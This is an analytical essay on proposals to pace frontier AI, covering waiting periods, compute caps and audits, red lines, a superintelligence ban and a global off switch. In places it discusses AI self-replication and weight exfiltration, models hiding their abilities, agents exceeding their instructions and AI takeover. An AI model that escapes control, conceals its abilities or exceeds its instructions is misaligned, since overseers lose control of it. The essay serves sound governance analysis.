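Anthropic is trying a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh notes that work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the wait may get longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 he recommends that the law require, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors to keep up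 in the AI race. It also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

The company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns patterns from a vast amount of data, before developers train it to behave in particular ways. Amodei says no incident caused the delay, and Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. If the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it has met the condition.

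Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its classifiers get better at catching misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Anthropic's rivals were not obliged to wait with it, and the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

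In the comments on StanislavKrym's post about the pretraining delay, some readers doubted that it was a real sacrifice. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. A third pointed to the transfer of researchers, which is a sacrifice whatever the company's training schedule was. Anthropic could settle this by showing how it used its chips in those six weeks.

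### Counting compute

The AI Futures Project wants every frontier company to do this regularly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published on 18 November, it proposes verified compute allocation disclosures, followed by a limit on one kind of use. The process would work like this:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records who owns it, which chips it uses and for how long, its code and data, and any AI agent that started it.
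2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. People and AI models then classify each job according to whether it helps to make AI more capable.
3. The company publishes the totals.
4. An outside auditor verifies them.
5. The company, or a regulator, caps the share that goes to improving capabilities.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the idea with an imaginary company, before and after it shifts its compute.

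| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development to improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

Work on capabilities falls from 66% of total compute to 20%. Most of the compute this frees goes to customers, whose share rises by 32 percentage points. Safety and other research gains 7 points and almost triples. The company could therefore earn more while it slowed down, which makes the cap easier for investors to accept than a halt. Halt advocates have reason to be less pleased, because the cap limits only the share of compute spent on capabilities, and the company could use the extra money to buy more chips. If a company cut its capabilities work from 66% to 15%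 but doubled its total compute every year, its capabilities compute would return to the original amount in just over two years. A lasting slowdown would need a cap that kept falling, or a limit on total compute as well.

The hardest part is classifying research as safety or capabilities work. Suppose a team finds a better way to make models follow instructions. Users are safer because the model does what they mean, but the model is also more useful and may be better at research. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder for companies to relabel ordinary research as safety research, but the cap would then restrict some valuable safety work, particularly experiments that involve training strong models. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot give a crisp definition, but they think the exact boundary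 matters little as long as a company cannot use the exempt compute to make large gains in capability.

The website version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), suggests a new disclosure every two weeks. Each would include an estimate of its own error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 exempt projects, which the auditor would pick at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the exempt compute went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project, but the chance would fall to 45% if the share were a fiftieth. The descriptions would also have to be honest enough for a reader to recognise the project as capabilities work.

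Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, since a real limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat. Executives might lie, or staff might hide work from them. A company might run research on computers outside its own accounts. Some customers' contracts also prevent the company from keeping their conversations, so an auditor could not read those to check whether the work was really the company's own. With further safeguards, Dean and Larsen think auditors could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of the company's total, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%. They would first put the disclosures in the safety plans that California law requires, then move them to documents with more serious penalties, such as financial reports.

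A waiting period needs the same accounting of compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that an inspector would have to verify that the company was not running the restricted model internally, and that it was not doing its research through the public version or on undeclared chips. He argues similarly that a ban on large training runs fails if a single data centre escapes notice. A system for counting compute would therefore help people who want a cap, a waiting period or a complete halt. It could also help a company that slows down on its own convince its rivals that it has done so.

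### How much time each measure would buy

The AI Futures Project has used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of each measure. Lifland reports results for two milestones: the earlier is AI that matches the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research, and the later is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
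|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The later milestone is delayed more because the wait has had more time to take effect and progress is faster by then. All the figures are medians of wide ranges. For the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. If companies could avoid the wait by upgrading in small steps, the delay would be shorter. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that Anthropic keeps the wait in place throughout the period of rapid progress, which it has not promised to do.

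The six-week pretraining delay has a much smaller effect. In Lifland's model, it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers can keep developing better methods while they wait, then use them when the run begins. Lifland calls these unused methods a "software overhang" and warns that they could cause a sudden burst of progress or that someone could steal them. The delay may still be worthwhile if it leads to better security, which the model does not measure.

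A 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would have the largest effect. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that it would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very fast self-improvement, by a year. That milestone differs from the two in the table, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The figures also come from the group that proposed the cap, so another team's model would be a useful check. But the gap between a year and a few weeks is large enough that modest errors would not change the ranking.

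Amodei said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If these estimates are right, the waiting period he proposes would provide only a few months of that time. The rest would have to come from his rule on capability thresholds or from coordination with other countries.

Lifland and Dean compared caps on research compute with waiting periods in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). They think caps are about as good or slightly better, but the choice seems close enough to them that campaigners should pursue whichever is easier to get. Ideally they would combine the two, because a cap slows work immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run. They also consider a freeze, under which a company could not use any model above a fixed level of ability for AI research, however long it waited.

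### Safety cases or compute

Another approach ties the speed of development to evidence of safety. A company submits a safety case before it uses a new model, and if outside auditors find it unconvincing, the company must stop until it has addressed their concerns. Amodei's rule on capability thresholds works similarly. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would also rather block the internal use of risky models than reallocate compute.

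This approach is attractive because it slows development only as much as safety requires. A company with excellent safeguards could go faster than a careless one, so companies would have a reason to improve their safeguards. A cap on research compute gives no such reward, because it slows safe and dangerous research alike. The difference between a 15% cap and a 20% cap also does not correspond to any particular level of risk.

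In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) raises two main objections on behalf of the AI Futures Project. The first is that the auditors would intervene too late. He compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than expected. The second is that research can be dangerous before anyone uses the resulting model, because a thief could steal a new training method and build a harmful model with it.

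His other objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement of long, technical arguments while under heavy pressure to let the company continue. Westover expects that they would usually give in, and that companies would then carry on as before with official approval. Anthropic's inconclusive tests for biological risk suggest that he is right to worry.

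A strict auditor could draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If no convincing safety case is possible, every dangerous model would fail, and the policy would amount to a halt. Halt advocates would welcome that, but it is one reason companies and governments would probably not let auditors be so strict. A cap avoids this dispute because it limits speed without requiring anyone to decide whether a model is safe. It leads to smaller disputes about which jobs count as capabilities work, which auditors can settle one at a time.

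The two methods could work together. A cap could apply from the start, and a regulator could relax it for a company that made a good safety case or tighten it after an incident. Lifland describes a similar approach, in which officials adjust the pace as they observe events. He supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, although he thinks disputes about when to use it are unavoidable. He still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

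### Whether safety requires delay

Most arguments for pacing assume that safety work needs more time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University examines whether it might need more compute instead. In the model, a company divides a growing stock of compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimize the total risk of catastrophe without taking too much service away from customers or delaying any new capability past a deadline.

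Extra compute for safety can come from either customers or capabilities research, and it supports the same amount of safety work either way. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but taking it from research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each one arrives. The delay also means that the company spends longer at each level of capability, exposed to its dangers, and that customers wait longer for better services. Gan finds that the better source depends on how much customers would gain from completed frontier development. If they would gain a lot, the regulator should take the compute from customers. If the gain is below a certain threshold, the regulator should take some from capabilities research as well.

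In Gan's main calculation, customers pay for the safety work, and most of it happens early. This arrangement lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule he tested that also slowed capabilities research lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point.

The extra safety work removes about half of the accumulated danger in both cases, so the two results are more alike than they look. If danger builds up steadily to a total of *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). The extra work lowers *H* from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

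Gan's result suggests nearly the opposite of the AI Futures Project's example, in which most of the compute taken from capabilities research goes to customers. The result would suit opponents of a halt, since it suggests that companies could achieve most of the benefit without a delay. But the model assumes that compute reliably produces useful safety knowledge. If progress depends more on the time people need to think, run experiments in sequence and notice their mistakes, delay is worth more than the model implies. The deadlines also rule out a slowdown of many years, so the model cannot show that a long one would fail. Gan adds that committing compute to safety before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside unless the research also makes AI more capable, which again raises the problem of classifying research. Halt advocates would also be unlikely to accept a policy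 that left a 51% or even a 14% chance of catastrophe.

### Who should set the pace

Some critics object less to slowing down than to Anthropic's role in it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. He adds in a summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei's second essay came out less than two weeks after the shares began trading, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

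A limit on everyone's speed could benefit a leading company by making it harder for rivals to catch up, which is a good reason for someone other than that company to write the rules. A limit could still be a good idea, and a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to move senior researchers away from capabilities work.

Karpf also thinks that Amodei's proposals "fall apart in the details". Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks obey supervisors because the government can punish them. An evaluator invited by a company can report a problem but cannot make the company fix it. The November essay partly answers this criticism, since the proposed law would make the evaluators compulsory and let the government block training. The criticism still applies until a legislature passes a similar law.

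In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes taking the decision away from companies and national governments and giving it to a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity. This would deal with the conflict of interest, but companies in the United States and China would obey the assembly only if their governments made them.

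Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, considers a pause a blunder because progress would resume later from a worse position, but he finds pacing more promising. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents can accuse supporters of wanting things they do not want, and supporters can promise benefits that would never appear. He expects governments to attempt some form of pacing soon, and fears that they will adopt a flawed one if nobody has worked out a better one first.

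Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months. If China kept its present speed, a speed limit that delayed American companies by two months would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead, and a year's delay would use up all of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would slow down too. These companies learn partly by training on the output of American models and might steal American methods, so weaker models and fewer discoveries in the United States would leave them less to copy. How far this protects the lead depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Amodei would also tighten controls on exports to China.

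People who want much stronger restraint welcome most of these measures but think they don't go far enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm. Amodei also hopes that Anthropic's example will lead other companies to adopt better practices, but Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He doesn't think improving rivals' behaviour is a good enough reason for a company to speed up the race. Lifland calls Anthropic's 14-day wait "non-negligible" and likes that it gives the company practice, but he still prefers an immediate pause.

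Larsen and Dean think the year's delay from their own cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They think governments should use that year to prepare a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A (a verified slowdown by the United States and China) or Plan S (an international halt).

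## Red lines and a prohibition that can be lifted

Waiting periods and compute caps slow all capabilities research, but governments could instead forbid particular results. A red line forbids one AI behaviour or use outright and leaves everything else legal, so developers can continue until someone shows that they have crossed it. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, by contrast, calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it.

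The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's tests for biological risk, for instance, did not show whether its models were dangerous or safe. A developer with results like these could continue under a red line but would have to stop if a prohibition covered the model.

### What the red lines forbid

Chinese and Western scientists agreed on an early list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024, as part of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the list as *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. They also wanted to prohibit systems that help people build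 weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, has a much wider following. Its signatories urge governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Some work at frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. More than 90 organisations have also signed, including PauseAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

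The organisers give examples of red lines without endorsing any particular one. Some would prohibit uses of AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern the systems themselves, and would prohibit developers from building one that nobody can shut down immediately if people lose control of it, or releasing one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction.

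Red lines on how AI is used are easier to agree on, partly because they don't restrict development. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, which didn't require either country to train fewer models. A government could also build superintelligence while observing the red lines that UN Secretary-General António Guterres described in a 2026 speech published by the United Nations. He said that AI must not violate human rights and that humans must make the high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing.

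Governments had not reached the agreement by early December 2026. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported on 24 November that Guterres was calling for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, a target about eleven months after the deadline. The organisers' own plan was more modest than the text people signed. The organisers hoped that by the end of 2026 there would be either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments to launch them.

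People have found it easier to agree on areas of risk than on specific red lines. The organisers report that the same six areas, including loss of control and cyberattacks, came up at each of their workshops. But The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which describes one of these meetings, says that its red lines do not represent full consensus among the participants.

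The organisers point to earlier treaties as proof that rivals can agree on such limits. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile of nerve agent, but they have no comparable way to measure whether an AI model can escape from its developer.

### An AI that copies itself

Agreeing on a red line still leaves much to settle, including whether it forbids an ability or an act. The organisers' example on self-replication would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". If "capable" is taken literally, a developer crosses the line by training a model that could copy itself, even if the model never does. Testers would have to detect that ability, and models may hide it. If the line forbids only the act,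 nobody crosses it until a copy is already running, perhaps out of reach.

"Explicit human authorization" is no easier to apply. Three hypothetical cases show why:

- A user asks an agent to set up an AI model on a rented server. The agent installs a copy of the model it runs on, though the user never asked for that one.
- An agent starts fifty more agents to share its work. They all use the same weights in the same data centre, so nothing has escaped, but there are now fifty-one of them.
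- A model chooses and runs the experiments that produce its successor. Engineers approved the project but not the individual steps.

A rule that covered all three would ban ordinary products, since companies already sell agents that work in teams. A narrower rule might cover only copies of the weights running on computers that neither the developer nor its customers control. That is closer to what people fear, but it would leave out the third case, recursive self-improvement, which may be the most dangerous.

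The developer is the most likely to notice an escape, at least if it keeps its weights private. A company renting a server to the escaped model would see only a paying customer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending that out of a data centre at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. If the developer limits outgoing data to one megabit a second, it takes about three months, which gives the security team much longer to notice. A developer that has published the weights can't detect an escape this way, because thousands of people download them and one more copy looks like all the others.

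But a developer may overlook what its agents do, as OpenAI did for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and it has good reason not to report a violation that would shut down its work. The UK's AI minister told Parliament about several agents that had exceeded their instructions that summer (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The incidents he named came from reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, which had been running the agents. A government that relies on such reports can miss violations that developers don't notice or choose not to disclose.

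The organisers would give the job to national regulators and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could check systems from any company or country. They also cite a forecast that AI will probably be able to copy itself and spread across the internet by about 2027. The international body does not exist yet, so it would have to be set up very quickly to catch the first case.

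### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* avoids most of these details. It is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it:

1. Experts have reached a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. The public firmly supports going ahead, which the text calls "strong public buy-in".

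Both conditions have to hold. If scientists were satisfied but the public was not, the ban would stay. AI short of superintelligence would remain legal, so someone can sign and still want better medical AI or be happy with today's chatbots.

The Future of Life Institute counts 71,390 signatures, about 5,000 of them from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. Bloomberg noted that the first signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. They probably agree on little else about AI. The organisers say they kept the text short to create common knowledge of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. A vague sentence suits that purpose better than a precise one, because each added detail would give somebody a reason not to sign.

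The Institute's best-known earlier appeal, the open letter of March 2023, asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Such a pause ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. The prohibition in the Statement has no end date, although Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in the title of his post, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, that it is not permanent.

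### Defining superintelligence before it exists

Legislators need a definition of superintelligence that a court can apply before anyone has built it. The UK government has used this difficulty as a reason for caution. When Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, raised the matter in January 2026, the government answered that people still debate how to define superintelligence and whether it can be achieved, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

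The Statement's definition requires a system to outperform all humans, and nobody can establish that without building and testing the system, by which time the ban has failed. A company could also truthfully say that it was only making a better assistant. Sanders and Casar set a lower bar, which risks banning models that already exist. They would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

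ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law for the UK, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Defining it by the harm it could do describes the danger better than comparing it with human test scores. The bill would allow a system that was brilliant at mathematics but could not threaten the state, and might ban a less brilliant one that was extremely good at hacking and persuasion. However, no tester can safely find out whether a system could overpower the army.

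The draft therefore also restricts what ControlAI calls precursors, which are easier to observe. The four skills it names are cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A model counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction. The draft separately bans automated AI research in which a model sets the aims or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. This would settle the third case of self-replication above, because approving the project as a whole would not be enough.

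Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI prefer to start with compute. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presents its treaty as a practical version of the Statement's prohibition. The treaty would limit the size of training runs and some kinds of research.

| What the law restricts | Proposed by | When an inspector could check |
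|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms or matches humans | Future of Life Institute; Sanders and Casar | After training |
| AI that could defeat the state | ControlAI | Perhaps only after a disaster |
| Precursor skills | ControlAI | During and after training |
| Automated AI research | ControlAI | While the research is under way |
| Training compute | Scher and colleagues | Before training |

The measures that inspectors can check earliest are also the least directly tied to the danger. A compute limit, for example, stops harmless models along with harmful ones, and it has to be lowered repeatedly as algorithms improve.

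In 1990, Britain forbade researchers to keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, although nobody could yet keep one alive that long. Peers discussed embryo research as a precedent for early legislation in a debate on superintelligence on 29 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The 14-day rule was workable because days are easy to count. ControlAI's nearest equivalent to that limit is a "material" improvement in a precursor skill, meaning one that a qualified expert would consider meaningful. Experts may disagree about which improvements qualify, particularly if a company is paying some of them.

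### Whether the ban could ever end

The Statement does not specify who decides whether scientists have reached a "broad" consensus, which could mean agreement among 60% of AI researchers or 95%. Opponents of a halt have reason to doubt that the conditions will ever hold, because a 95% threshold would let a small minority who expect disaster from any superintelligence keep the ban in force for good. If a government gets to decide, it could appoint a friendly panel and announce a consensus next month. "The public" could mean the voters of the country where the developer works or everyone who would have to live with the result.

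Supporters can answer that lasting disagreement among experts about whether a technology will kill everyone is a good reason not to build it. That argument is strong for people who think the risk is high, but much weaker for those who expect superintelligence to cure diseases and count the deaths during the wait. A more practical answer would be to name who decides whether the conditions for lifting the prohibition have been met. The UN has set up an Independent Scientific Panel on AI, and the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* already want it to report on which red lines experts agree on. The panel could also report on whether the Statement's first condition has been met, while legislatures or referendums dealt with the second.

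Scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone has built it. The Statement would let them study weaker systems, which a complete halt on frontier AI would not. How much they can learn from those systems is uncertain, because a method that controls a weaker model may fail on one that understands the method better than its designers do.

The Statement also doesn't name anyone to enforce the ban, but the bills based on the same idea do. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argued that the AI Security Institute should enforce it in Britain. Sanders and Casar would create a cabinet-level agency and punish offenders with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty".

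ControlAI would put the Home Secretary in charge. Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its models without the company watching, and the Home Secretary could order the company to stop a particular activity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for life. Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed. Neither good intentions nor a voluntary safety policy like Anthropic's would be a defence to a charge of deliberate development.

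ControlAI's draft is stricter than the Statement in that it contains no condition for lifting the ban. Superintelligence would remain illegal until Parliament repealed the law, whatever scientists and the public came to think.

### ControlAI's campaign

The draft had a long campaign behind it. In December 2025, California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported that over 100 British legislators, including a former AI minister, supported ControlAI's call for binding rules. The number later passed 125, according to Sobel, the Labour MP who took up the bill. In Canada, AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists Conservative and Bloc Québécois MPs and several senators as supporters of ControlAI's campaign.

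Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes him as saying that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The signatories came from all the main parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to press for similar limits in a Commons debate (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

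None of this has persuaded the government, which said the bill was not the right approach, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. However, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) adds that ministers were open to narrower measures against threats to national security, which might look more like red lines than a prohibition.

Even if it passed, the bill would apply only to work done in Britain, and a company could move its training abroad. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement, and the draft would oblige the government to seek one. Des Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, argues that such an agreement is likely because no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control and that would take away every state's sovereignty. This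 is true of uncontrollable superintelligence, but governments that race presumably believe they will be able to control theirs. Browne would have to persuade them that they are wrong.

### Who has to prove what

The precursor rules show how much a ban on superintelligence can restrict current AI development. Under ControlAI's draft, training a model specifically to become much better at autonomous hacking would be a crime. If a general model became better at hacking as a side effect, the court would presume that its developer had created a substantial risk of superintelligence. The developer could still avoid conviction by showing that it had acted reasonably and taken the required precautions, such as filtering its training data. But the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models can reliably complete has doubled every five months since late 2024, as Narayan told Parliament, and recent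 models have improved even faster. Almost any new frontier model would therefore trigger the presumption.

Halt advocates have good reason to like this rule, since a developer would have to justify its work before the danger was obvious. For the same reason, opponents will see it as effectively a halt. A company can show that it filtered its data, but it may be unable to show that an unexpected ability is harmless.

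Red lines have the opposite problem. Pachocki and Clinton could sign the Global Call without condemning their own employers' work, because that work stays legal until someone proves a violation. To a halt advocate, this means that companies can keep building more dangerous models until they reach a line whose position nobody knows. PauseAI's signature shows that some halt advocates will support red lines anyway, though probably as a first step.

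The scientists' dialogues have tried to combine red lines with a prohibition that can be lifted. At their first meeting, in 2023, Yoshua Bengio called on developers to demonstrate safety before training and deploying AI systems. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records Stuart Russell agreeing that developers who could not do so must not build the systems, "Full stop". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a later statement from the dialogues that would require frontier developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines. The red lines would still define what is forbidden, but a developer with inconclusive results could no longer continue.

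For opponents of a halt, this combination has an advantage over the Statement, because each developer could meet the requirement separately, without waiting for a worldwide consensus about superintelligence. The requirement would also apply much sooner, to models that are clearly not superintelligent. A government could limit it to models above a certain level of ability and leave the burden of proof on the regulator for less capable ones. Halt advocates would want that level set below today's best models, and the companies would want it set above the models they are about to train.

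## Building a global off switch before deciding to use it

Governments cannot enforce a ban, a cap or a pause unless they know where the chips are and can shut them down. MIRI proposes building that ability first and deciding later whether to use it. It calls this an off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict or stop dangerous AI development worldwide. The most drastic use would be a halt, but governments could also use it to stop a single runaway model or project.

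In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, Barnett and Scher accept that the halt they want, which might last decades, has too little political support. They expect broader support for an off switch, because people can want the ability to stop AI without agreeing on how dangerous it is. The same controls would also help against terrorists who use AI.

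### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher compare the off switch with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In a US national project, the government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Under a light touch, companies make most decisions, much as they do now. Under a threat of sabotage, countries hold back one another's AI by threatening to attack dangerous projects. The table gives Barnett and Scher's ratings of the risks.

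| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They prefer the off switch because they consider the risks of the other three unacceptable. However, the first row rates an off switch together with a halt. If governments built the switch and never used it, companies could still lose control of a model, so the low rating in that column depends on a halt that opponents have not agreed to.

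### What already works

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list 35 measures that could contribute to a halt. In July 2025 they judged that 15 faced no technological obstacle, 12 needed significant work, and 8 lacked even a working prototype. These are some of the measures that deal with chips:

| Task | No technological obstacle | Significant work needed | No working prototype |
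|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Track shipments; inspect data centres | Move chips to declared data centres | Track location through the chip itself |
| Control their use | Shut down or restrict whole data centres | Make chips that run models but cannot train them efficiently | Enforce rules through secure hardware on the chip |
| Control production | Detect new chip factories; shut factories down | Inspect working factories; restrict equipment | Verify that new chips contain the required controls |

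According to MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from April 2026, building the whole infrastructure could take years.

### Finding the chips

Manufacturers know where they send new chips, so governments could start tracking shipments immediately, but resale and smuggling make the records less reliable. To help with this, governments could check a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up. However, he could copy the chip's secret key to a machine near the server, so the key has to be stored in secure hardware.

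Barnett and colleagues gave tracking through hardware their lowest grade, which now looks too pessimistic. The Semiconductor Industry Association called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it could do the tracking. Foster said that Nvidia had put nothing in writing.

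On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China. The software should help track chips held by customers who cooperate, but smugglers have a strong incentive to disable it.

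Congress may soon make some tracking compulsory. It is considering three bills:

- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The draft allows for inspections, written statements from companies, or location signals from the chips.
- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.
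- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and require American permission to service restricted machines there.

Supporters moved to add the bills to the annual defence bill in July, and China denounced the bills (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that the bills' chances improved after news reports that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include the bills.

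The bills were not yet law on 4 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Nvidia had helped get a similar measure removed from the previous year's defence bill.

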